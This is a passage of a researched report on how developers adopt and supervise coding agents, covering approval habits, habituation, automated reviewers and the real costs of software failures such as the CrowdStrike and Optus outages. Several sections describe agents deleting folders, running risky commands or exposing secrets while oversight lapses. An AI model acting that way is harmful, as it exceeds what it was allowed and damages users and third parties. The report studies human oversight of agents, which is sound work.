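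The timing also counts against low stakes as the main cause. Programmers could restore old versions of code long before coding agents existed, and the idea that bugs are merely annoying probably predates agents too. Adoption took off in 2025, when agents became good enough to be worth using. The belief that stakes were low had hardly changed, so it cannot explain the sudden rise, though it can help explain why adoption met so little resistance.

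Other low-stakes fields have not adopted agents as widely as software has. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were most willing to delegate travel and communication, but agents are far less common in those fields than in coding. Haldar's example of marketing suggests why. A poor campaign hurts few people, but its results come in months later, so neither the agent nor its trainers get quick feedback. Low stakes do not make an agent good at a job, even if they make people willing to use it.

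Perceived low stakes may still be part of the explanation. Anthropic argues that models can already handle more independence than users give them, which suggests that something other than ability limits how much people let agents do. One possible limit is willingness to delegate, which perceived stakes could affect.

### A comparison that would separate them

The cleanest comparison would be between two software projects that differ mainly in their stakes, such as the code for an insulin pump and the code for a music player. Both would use the same programming language, have equally thorough tests and have access to the same agents. If tests and training data explain adoption, both teams should use agents about equally, but if stakes matter, the pump team should use them less.

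A gap in adoption would still not show whether developers' caution or the rules for medical devices caused it. To separate the two, a researcher would need to study software that is dangerous but lightly regulated. Slow adoption there would point to caution, and fast adoption to the importance of gatekeepers. The researcher would also have to ask the developers how serious they thought an error would be, because the explanation depends on their beliefs, not the actual danger.

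Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Stack Overflow's April survey comes closest. It found lower daily use of agents in energy and healthcare than in software development, which fits the low-stakes explanation. But daily use was higher in fintech than in software development and lower in banking, although both industries handle other people's money. The difference between them more likely comes from older systems, stricter rules or company culture than from the size of the losses an error could cause. The survey also did not compare how well the industries test their code.

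Public projects on GitHub could supply some of the missing data, because their tests are visible and researchers already count the traces that agents leave there, but companies keep most safety-critical software private. An easier test would use O*NET's question about how serious a mistake at work would be, since Lee and colleagues already drew on that database for their lists of tasks. Adding the answers to the analysis would show whether occupations where people rate mistakes as more serious use agents less, after allowing for pay, education and what AI can do. This would measure the effect that the low-stakes explanation assumes, though it would not settle the case of software, where developers' answers are mixed.

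## Do developers watch agents more closely when more is at stake?

In one survey, developers working on dangerous systems reported checking coding agents less than other developers did. If developers leave agents alone because they think little can go wrong, we would expect those who know their software can hurt people to check more.

### Approving without a close look

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. They recruited participants through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The survey separated code review, which means reading the changes an agent has written, from action approval, which means deciding, while the agent works, whether it may run a command, open a file or connect to an outside service. An action can do damage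 that doesn't show up in the code, for example if the agent uploads a file of passwords.

Respondents rated how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. They took somewhat more care over the riskier types, with 21% often approving requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside services.

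Sixty-five respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven action types, they approved without close review more often than the other respondents did. They had described their systems as dangerous themselves, so they were aware of the stakes.

Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review the agents' actions less closely. Wu and colleagues asked respondents whether they knew of any security or privacy incident, or any worrying practice, involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not, an odds ratio of about 3. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for the recruitment channel. The odds ratio fell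 only to 2.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.32 to 5.78.

Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be chance. But developers who read the diff, a line-by-line display of what changed, were less likely to skip a close look when approving destructive commands, requests for secrets or customer data, and changes to live systems.

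Respondents' worries had little connection with the precautions they took. About two thirds were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and a similar share about agents running unsafe commands. Those who worried more removed sensitive details from their prompts more often, but they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

### How much weight the survey can bear

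All of this is self-reported, and the sample is not random. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions. Of these, 251 came from social-media recruits who finished in under 13 minutes. Others were incomplete or duplicates, failed an attention check, or came from bots that identified themselves as bots. This screening probably improved the data, but it may have removed honest people who answered quickly and missed some AI-written answers. The main results pointed the same way in both recruitment channels, though among the social-media recruits some estimates on risk awareness were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

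The comparison between dangerous and ordinary systems is less solid than the one about incidents. Wu and colleagues don't give the size of the six differences or report adjusting for experience with agents. The same 65 people answered all seven questions, so the six differences are not independent confirmations. "Operational harm" is also broader than injury or death, since it could include a stalled warehouse. Respondents who tend to tick many boxes might report both dangerous work and frequent approvals.

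The survey collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show cause and effect. Developers who approve requests loosely may run into more incidents and become more aware as a result, which would be enough to produce the link between awareness and loose approval.

The looser approvals may also have an innocent explanation, since the requests concern what an agent does while it works, and the danger of a heart monitor lies in the finished product. If its maker tests every version for months, its developers can reasonably worry less about an agent's web searches. Wu and colleagues accept that approving familiar or low-risk actions without close review can be sensible. But later testing would explain only why these developers were no stricter than others, not why they were looser. They approved six of the seven action types more freely, including at least three of the four that involved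 secrets, private data, live systems or destructive commands.

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy respondents gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Testing was rated 4 or 5 by 53% of respondents and planning by 34%, but 12% still supervised agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning. The researchers suspect that habit and convenience matter more in practice than the stakes of each task, partly because many agents apply permissions to a whole session or project.

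The 2.1% does not measure the effect of stakes, though. "Testing" includes testing software for both a game and a pacemaker, and if a developer were strict only about the pacemaker, that difference would count toward the 70.3% of variation that the model left unexplained.

### Careful about the request, less so about the software

Developers say that risk makes them more careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who build software with agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70.1% said they watched agents more closely when the work was important or risky. Many also set absolute limits, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights.

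This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, because they compared different people, whereas Salerno and colleagues asked people how they adjust from one situation to another. A developer of medical software may check a delete request more carefully than a read request, and still check both less carefully than a web developer does. People may also overstate how careful they are.

Most of the cues that made people more careful were features of the request, such as whether it deleted something or came as a surprise. Only 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, although strangers are far more likely to depend on work projects. The payroll error from the first section would have shown none of these cues in the request, because the agent edited one expected line, in the right folder, to do what the developer had asked.

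Accountability had a narrow effect at Microsoft. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, emailed 8,000 of the company's developers and analysed detailed answers from 448. The developers described in their own words where they did and did not want AI over the next one to three years. The researchers, with the help of three language models, placed each answer on a five-level scale:

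1. The AI has no part in the task.
2. The AI makes suggestions.
3. The AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it.
4. The AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
5. The AI works alone.

About three quarters of the answers were at level 3 or below. Developers who felt more responsible for a task's outcome were less likely to move from level 2 to level 3, the first level at which the AI does the work. Each additional standard deviation of accountability multiplied the odds of this move by 0.82, which would lower a 60% chance to about 55%. Accountability had no clear effect on the move from level 3 to level 4, where approval becomes optional, or on the level of autonomy overall. Wu and colleagues describe the survey as finding that developers accepted less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome, but this is true only of the move from level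 2 to level 3.

Accountability also differs from stakes, since a developer can feel fully responsible for a trivial task or barely responsible for a component that ends up in an ambulance. Task value, which the survey measured as importance to the project and to the developer's own goals, made no measurable difference. The survey had no questions about who else an error might hurt.

The developers accepted more AI autonomy in the group of tasks that included testing, code review and security than in writing code (the odds were 1.67 times as high), often because they saw the AI as an extra safeguard. They accepted much less autonomy in design and planning, where one developer warned that a misunderstanding "can derail entire projects". These preferences may follow the stakes for the developer's own team, since a derailed project mainly hurts the company, while a missed security flaw can hurt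 its customers.

Differences between people again mattered most. The tasks and traits that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted, and allowing each developer a personal baseline raised that to 49%. Developers who were more comfortable with risk tended to accept more autonomy, as did those with more AI experience.

### Why people stop reading

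Developers who know about a risk might still not check for it if checking seems not worth the effort. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's requests is harmful, and reading a request carefully takes 30 seconds, or 50 cents of a developer's time. The developer then spends about $500 on reading for every harmful request. If careful reading always catches the harmful request, it is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than $500. If it catches only one in six, the harm has to exceed $3,000. A developer who counts a patient's injury should therefore read every request, but one who counts only their own lost time can rationally skip them all. This explains some of the approvals given without careful reading, but fewer of those given by people who know their systems are dangerous. Three psychological mechanisms could explain the rest.

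The first is habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

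Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces permission requests, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Developers doing real work might do better. The decline over a session is consistent with habituation, but it accounts for only a small part of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests from earlier work, or they may not have understood what they were reading.

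Some evidence suggests that poor understanding is one reason people don't watch agents more closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the permission request gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, but people do seem to push back when an agent shows them something they can judge.

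People can also approve bad requests before they tire of being asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of just 18 actions, such as sorting email and planning a trip. One group approved each action, another let the assistant decide when to ask, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

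A similar drift may affect code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

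Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these figures better than justified trust, because a reviewer who trusts an agent for good reasons would still inspect its work. But people comment mostly when they find something wrong. If the agents were improving, as they probably were in 2025, reviewers would approve more and comment less while reading just as carefully. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time.

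The second mechanism is complacency. People monitor a machine less once it is usually right, especially when they are busy with something else. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they relaxed after an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline said of the code, "I'm not going to read anything." At Microsoft, developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to make their own approval optional. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was more common among those who found it hard to monitor agents while doing other work.

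Complacency could be worse on dangerous systems that are well run. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the less often an automatic system fails, the less practice its operators get at catching the remaining failures. An agent in a project with excellent tests would rarely cause visible trouble, so its developers would get little practice at catching its mistakes.

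### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event in which only luck prevented a disaster. People often find it reassuring when they should take it as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure, depending on the version. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and they rated the manager who failed differently from both.

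In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data and gave some participants an extra paragraph about past near misses. Those participants chose the riskier option more often and felt the situation was less risky, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

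This mechanism best fits a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. After a year of lucky escapes, a developer could feel safer without lowering their estimate of the chance of disaster. Some of that confidence is justified, since a clean record is evidence of safety. But if a harm occurs on average once in 10,000 commands, a developer has about a 90% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without seeing it.

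Near misses do not always reassure people. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why people are so often unprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. The researchers explain on PreventionWeb that people can see the same event as evidence that a system is resilient or that it is vulnerable. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, people may conclude that the city is safe or that it was nearly destroyed.

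Suppose an agent deletes a folder and the developer restores it from the project's history. The developer could conclude that backups work, or that the agent deletes folders. Because so many software errors can be undone, developers probably see many events like this, and the first conclusion is more comfortable. This might help explain why respondents who knew of incidents were looser with agents, if those incidents had never hurt them or if they thought such things happened to other people. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues did not ask how respondents interpreted the incidents.

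### Watching instead of approving

Developers who let agents act without approving each step may still supervise them closely. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on auto-approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may be moving their attention from approving actions to monitoring them. In their survey, 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Developers may well learn more from reading the output for a minute than from approving ten commands one by one.

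A developer watching an agent can stop it when it heads in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

The most severe failures may also be the hardest to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure and described them to 73 experienced users of agents. The participants rated the more severe kinds as harder to notice. Those who had experienced a kind of failure thought it easier to notice than those who had not, but exposure of sensitive information was the kind that the fewest participants had experienced. The study measured opinions about how noticeable failures would be and did not test whether people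 noticed them.

Some developers who stop approving each of an agent's actions don't start monitoring it instead. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 40.2% sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents kept logs of what agents did or audited them. Developers who gave agents more autonomy approved requests more loosely and did not use more safeguards to compensate. It is still unknown whether they watched more closely, which Wu and colleagues list as a hypothesis for others to test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that developers must often oversee agents across several projects at once, under time pressure, which leaves less attention for each.

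Some developers delegate part of their supervision to other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers delegated review more than any other part of supervision, but they often kept a final human check because, as one said, "agents and humans catch different types of errors."

Claude Code's automatic reviewer does a similar job for individual actions. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so the edit that made payroll workers lose their last entry would fall outside its scope. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, so developers have to recognise which changes those are.

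## What do software failures cost, and do they kill people?

Software errors are most obviously dangerous in aircraft and medical machines. Faulty flight-control software helped cause two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. But people who call bugs "annoying" are thinking of ordinary software, such as accounting systems, security tools and the programs that run phone networks. Failures of all three have also preceded deaths. The evidence that the failures caused the deaths ranges from a statistical study of hospital records to what bereaved families told an inquiry. In every case below, people made the mistake without help from coding agents.

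### A faulty update and 759 hospitals

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches companies' computers for signs of an attack. It runs in the core of Windows, so when Falcon crashes, the whole computer crashes. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to millions of computers at once. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, one part of the program now expected 21 pieces of data while another part supplied only 20, and the computer crashed when the program tried to read the missing 21st. Earlier tests had passed because none needed that piece.

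CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already installed it. They kept crashing and could not receive the repair over the internet, so someone had to go to each one and fix it by hand. This took many organisations hours or days.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured disruption at US hospitals during the outage. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every three hours to detect cyberattacks, so they had two weeks of normal readings to compare with. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of addresses that answered fell outside its usual range by two standard deviations or more. They also checked the connection points through which hospitals share electronic patient records. By one or both methods, they found disruptions at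 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). The record-sharing connections normally had about six failures a day, but had 128 on 19 July.

Four researchers then classified the 1,098 failed services by purpose. They judged that 239 (22%) served patients directly, including fetal monitoring, access to scans, and the portals where staff read patients' records. Another 169, such as staff schedules, kept the hospital running, and most of the rest were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, though about 8% of the outages lasted more than two days.

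An outage like this could hurt patients. A doctor who cannot open a patient's record may miss an allergy, and a scan that would have changed the treatment may arrive hours late. On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals had delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures and that some local emergency call centres were down.

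But Tully and colleagues observed computers, not patients, so their study can't show whether anybody died. They acknowledge that staff may have worked around dead connections. The jump from 6 to 128 failures is far too large to be chance, but the scans can't identify what caused a failure, and some of the 759 may have come from a separate outage in Microsoft's cloud that had begun the evening before.

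Nobody has found a death that the outage clearly caused, but such deaths would be hard to detect. Tully and colleagues know of no US body, public or private, that can monitor in near real time whether hospitals' technology is working. If a stroke patient died because a scan came late, the death certificate would list stroke as the cause, not the delay.

### Emergency calls that did not connect

The outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, resembles the router example from the first section, in which emergency calls lose their path through a network. Around midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers began upgrading a firewall, a system that controls which data may pass through a network.

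1. Engineers took the firewall out of service without first redirecting the calls that passed through it. According to RNZ (2025), Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions, and Nokia had chosen and approved the wrong method.
2. The network rerouted ordinary calls, but not calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number.
3. A phone that can't place an emergency call on its own network is supposed to use a competitor's. Many phones did not, a problem that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, described as unresolved.
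4. Callers heard nothing useful, and had to find another phone or go without an ambulance. When someone's heart has stopped, their chance of survival falls by roughly 7–10% with every minute without treatment.

The Optus outage lasted almost 14 hours. About 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, according to Information Age's report on Kerry Schott's independent review for Optus.

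The number of deaths is less certain. The first reports linked four deaths to the outage. Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, gave the Australian government's count as three. By July 2026, Information Age (2026) was reporting two. Even a confirmed link means only that someone died after a call failed. It does not establish that an ambulance would have saved them, and someone who was already dying might have died anyway.

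Staff had rated this upgrade as low risk. Engineers could restore the equipment, but staff had misjudged the risk to callers. Three Nokia engineers had also reviewed the chosen method, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists their review among the ten mistakes Schott identified. The error therefore got past both a risk rating and a human review, the two safeguards developers most often rely on when they let an agent work alone.

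Schott concluded that only a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure could explain the mistakes, according to the news agency AAP. Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, objects to this focus on individuals, because much of the technology industry at least claims to review incidents without assigning blame. Disciplining or replacing the engineers might help Optus prevent another failure if they were unusually careless, but if they treated the job as routine because someone had rated it low risk, other engineers would probably have done the same.

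Optus was also slow to learn how bad the outage was. It told the government at 2:45 p.m., more than 14 hours after the upgrade began, and said seven minutes later that it had fixed the problem and that up to 10 calls were affected. The true number was over 450. In an earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, the first count of failed emergency calls was 228 and the eventual count was around 2,700, according to Critical Comms' *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*. Both first counts were too low by a factor of more than ten, so early reports that a failure hurt few people deserve little trust.

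In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of two legal obligations (ACMA, 2026). This figure counts breaches rather than callers.

### Hospitals under attack

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. Attackers usually get in by sending an employee a deceptive email or by using a known software flaw, or vulnerability, so only some attacks can be traced to faulty code. The criminals bear the main blame for all of them. Still, these attacks are the best evidence of what happens to patients when a hospital's software stops working, because there have been enough of them to study statistically.

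Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, combined a list of attacks on hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with insurance claims from Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack, then recovered within three weeks. An earlier draft, which covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, reported that ambulances brought 26% fewer patients to the emergency room and that Medicare payments for outpatient imaging fell by 44%.

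Hospitals under attack turn patients away, so those they admit afterwards may be sicker or healthier than usual. To avoid this problem, the researchers focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. But those patients also differ from others, because sicker people tend to stay longer, and someone who stays for twenty days is ten times as likely to be there on any given date as someone who stays for two.

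The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not attacked. There, patients who were present on the date died more often than patients who had already left, by 2.8 percentage points. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 4.0 points. The difference, about 1.2 points, is the estimated effect of the attack, and it rose slightly after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and treatment.

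They repeated the analysis with a second comparison group, made up of hospitals that suffered an attack at least five weeks later.

| Version of the study | Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients | Increase over the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | same state, not attacked | 12.7 | 34% |
| Published | attacked later | 14.0 | 38% |
| Earlier draft | same state, not attacked | 7.7 | 21% |
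| Earlier draft | attacked later | 12 | 36% |

The published estimates have wide margins of error. For the first row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the estimate stayed similar (11.5) but became too uncertain to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The result also changed between the draft and the published paper, which suggests that it depends somewhat on how the researchers set up the analysis.

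The earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, raises a more serious doubt. It found that deaths in hospital rose, but it found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Attacks may change where people die. If a hospital's computers are down and it can't arrange to send a dying patient home or to a hospice, the patient dies in the hospital instead, and the death rate there rises even though nobody died sooner. An extra death per hundred may also be harder to detect within 30 days, because more people die in that period even without an attack.

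In the draft, the estimated effects were also larger in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care (13 to 19 extra deaths per 1,000) and among Black patients (22 to 23). If attacks kill people, worse attacks should have larger effects, but worse attacks would also delay more discharges. The study makes it likely, but does not prove, that ransomware kills some hospital patients.

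*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* reviews case studies and staff's social media posts to describe how these attacks could harm patients. Staff reported that broken paging and door systems had prevented life-saving care, that they had lost track of patients when bed monitoring failed, and that blood products became unavailable when networked fridges went down. These individual accounts show how patients might be harmed, but not how often each kind of harm happens.

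Ransomware attacks on hospitals have probably caused a small number of deaths. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, quotes an estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Those totals fit the draft's rates if about 5,500 patients were in hospital when the attacks began. At the published rates, the same number of patients would give 70 to 77 deaths, and the margins of error would widen that range to about 20 to 125. The estimate leaves out younger patients, people with private Medicare plans and anyone admitted after an attack began, so the full total is higher, but still far below the roughly 40,000 people who die on US roads each year.

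Applying the 34% increase to an event like the CrowdStrike outage would be a mistake. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on that outage, reports that when a cyberattack forces hospitals onto emergency procedures, they use them for more than 24 days on average. After the CrowdStrike update, most hospital services were back the same day.

### Shortfalls that did not exist

Horizon is the accounting system used in British post offices, and people would not have thought of it as safety-critical. Fujitsu developed and supplied the software, which the Post Office began installing in 1999. Postmasters run most branches under contract to the Post Office and are responsible for the money in the till.

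The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show false losses or gains. One bug, named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, could freeze the screen when a postmaster tried to record a delivery of cash, and each further press of the "enter" key silently recorded the delivery again. At Dalmellington, this left the accounts £24,000 short although no cash was missing.

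The Post Office insisted that imaginary shortfalls were real and made many thousands of postmasters repay them under their contracts. Some used their pensions, sold heirlooms or remortgaged their homes to do so. The Post Office and public prosecutors also used Horizon figures as evidence of theft, fraud or false accounting. Williams thinks courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases where Horizon data played a part. At least another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted.

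Some of those convicted had pleaded guilty. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Categories of persons affected* explains that a theft conviction would probably mean prison, while someone who admitted false accounting might avoid it. Williams has no doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to admit the lesser charge. A guilty plea also meant that no court had to examine whether the missing money had ever existed.

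Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon, six of them by former postmasters. Williams says he cannot definitively find that Horizon caused all of these deaths, but he considers it a real possibility. He also heard from at least 59 people who had considered suicide because of their experiences, ten of whom had attempted it. This evidence is testimony, without a comparison group like the ransomware study's, but given what happened to these people, the connection is believable without much statistical support.

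The Post Office, rather than Horizon, was arguably responsible for this. Its staff chose to prosecute people and to deny that the system made mistakes, and Williams blames individuals and both institutions for wholly unacceptable behaviour. If managers had believed their postmasters, bugs like Dalmellington, which froze a screen, would have led only to some extra staff work and a few corrections. This also weakens the case for treating software errors as harmless, because the damage from a wrong number depends on what people do with it.

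Horizon also shows that noticing an error quickly does not ensure that it gets corrected. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that the system could produce false data, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they started using it. A High Court judge did not rule in the postmasters' favour until 2019, in a case brought by about 555 claimants. The people who noticed the errors had to rely on others to correct them, and those others had reasons not to look. About 10,000 people are now eligible for compensation. The inquiry has not yet published its remaining volumes, which will set out the evidence on who knew what.

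### Stolen data, lost time and lost trust

Most people harmed by software failures are never in physical danger. The CrowdStrike outage briefly shut some factories and ports and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Most people affected missed a connection, lost a day's work or spent a night on an airport floor.

The harm from stolen data is harder to assess, because people may suffer the consequences years later or not at all. Ransomware attacks on US health care exposed the health information of about 1.3 million people in 2016 and more than 16.5 million in 2021, according to the University of Minnesota. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the number affected by all health care breaches in 2024 at over 250 million, probably counting some people more than once. People whose data is exposed don't necessarily suffer identity theft, such as someone borrowing money in their name.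 The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that about 24 million people were victims of identity theft in 2021 and lost around $16 billion in total. Most victims can't know which leak, if any, supplied their details, so they can't tell whose software was at fault.

In September 2020, ransomware shut down systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, after attackers got in through a flaw in a widely used network product. An ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman to a hospital in another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. News reports called hers the first death caused by ransomware. Prosecutors investigated her death as a possible homicide but dropped that part of the case because they concluded that she would have died anyway.

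The political scientists Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez used surveys from around the time of this attack and found that exposure to it lowered people's confidence in the government, even though the government had not written the software or run the hospital's network. Surveys of this kind can't show how long such an effect lasts.

### Why the totals are unreliable

Estimates of what a software failure cost usually count what companies lost. Digital Health Insights reports that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the US by revenue, between $5 billion and $10 billion, and health care close to $2 billion. The insurer Parametrix published a similar estimate of $5.4 billion within days of the outage, long before companies had finished adding up their losses. Such estimates leave out losses to smaller firms, the rest of the world, and passengers and patients.

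The draft of the ransomware study estimates that an attack costs the average US hospital about $1.5 million in lost revenue, or 0.66% of its annual $228 million. The estimate starts from revenue of about $4.4 million a week and applies the measured fall for each type of care. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average cost of $10 million, almost seven times as much, for a hospital forced onto emergency procedures by an attack. The lower figure leaves out the cost of investigators, lawyers and new equipment, and the higher one may come mostly from serious attacks.

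The hospital's loss, even if measured precisely, would differ from the loss to society. The draft found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the emergency patients who would have gone to the attacked one, and much of the money went with them. Adding up the losses of attacked hospitals counts this money as lost to society. It also leaves out patient deaths, because a death doesn't appear as a loss in a hospital's accounts.

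These problems are worse in estimates for a whole country. The best-known figure comes from the Consortium for Information and Software Quality, an industry body, which put the cost of poor software quality in the United States at $2.41 trillion for 2022, about 9% of the country's economic output. Herb Krasner, who wrote the report, relied largely on other people's published estimates instead of measuring a sample of failures, and projected some of those estimates forward from earlier years. Synopsys, which then sold tools for finding flaws in software, sponsored the report.

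The total also combines very different kinds of cost. In the 2020 edition, which put the total at $2.08 trillion, about three quarters came from failures of software in use. The rest included cancelled projects and keeping old systems running. A company that abandons a project has wasted its own money. The report does not separate out the part of the $2.41 trillion that fell on third parties, which is the figure needed to judge how software affects them.

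The $2.41 trillion figure also doesn't subtract the cost of prevention. If a company had to spend $15 million on testing to avoid $10 million of failures, the $10 million would be a real cost of poor quality, but preventing it would leave society worse off. The figure is good evidence that poor quality has a large cost, but it is very little evidence of the cost's size, and it can't show how much better off anyone would be with better software.

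### Half an hour each

An outage can do a lot of harm without injuring anyone. If ten million people each lose half an hour, they lose five million hours in total. At $20 an hour, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation assumes for personal travel time, that is worth $100 million.

The same department uses a "value of a statistical life", $13.7 million for 2024, to decide which safety measures are worth paying for. The figure reflects what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. By this measure, the outage does as much harm as about seven deaths.

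Counting time instead of money gives nearly the same answer. Five million hours is about 570 years, or roughly seven 80-year lifetimes. The match is partly luck, since most people who die in accidents have already lived a good part of their lives.

Many people would reject the comparison and let ten million others wait half an hour to save one stranger, never mind seven. The value of short delays is also uncertain. Someone who loses phone signal for half an hour may do something else, and if the average loss were only $2, the outage would cost $20 million, equivalent to about one and a half deaths. But real outages can last much longer. The November 2023 Optus failure affected around 10 million customers and 400,000 businesses, some for as long as 12 hours.

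This estimate is most useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If an outage of this size had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, eliminating that risk would be worth up to $2 million a year. Two deaths, the latest number linked to the 2025 Optus outage, would add $27 million to the $100 million. Even when an outage kills people, most of its cost can be the time millions of people lost, valued at about $10 per person.

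## Is code written by AI less reliable or less secure?

People made all the mistakes in the previous section, so we can't tell from them whether agents do better or worse. The evidence so far suggests that agents often write code that works but that an attacker could exploit, though it is less clear that they do this more often than human programmers. In public projects, agents' changes seem to cause about as many known bugs as people's changes, or fewer. But agents make it easy to produce far more code, so the total number of flaws can rise even if each line is no worse.

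### How a missing check becomes a leak

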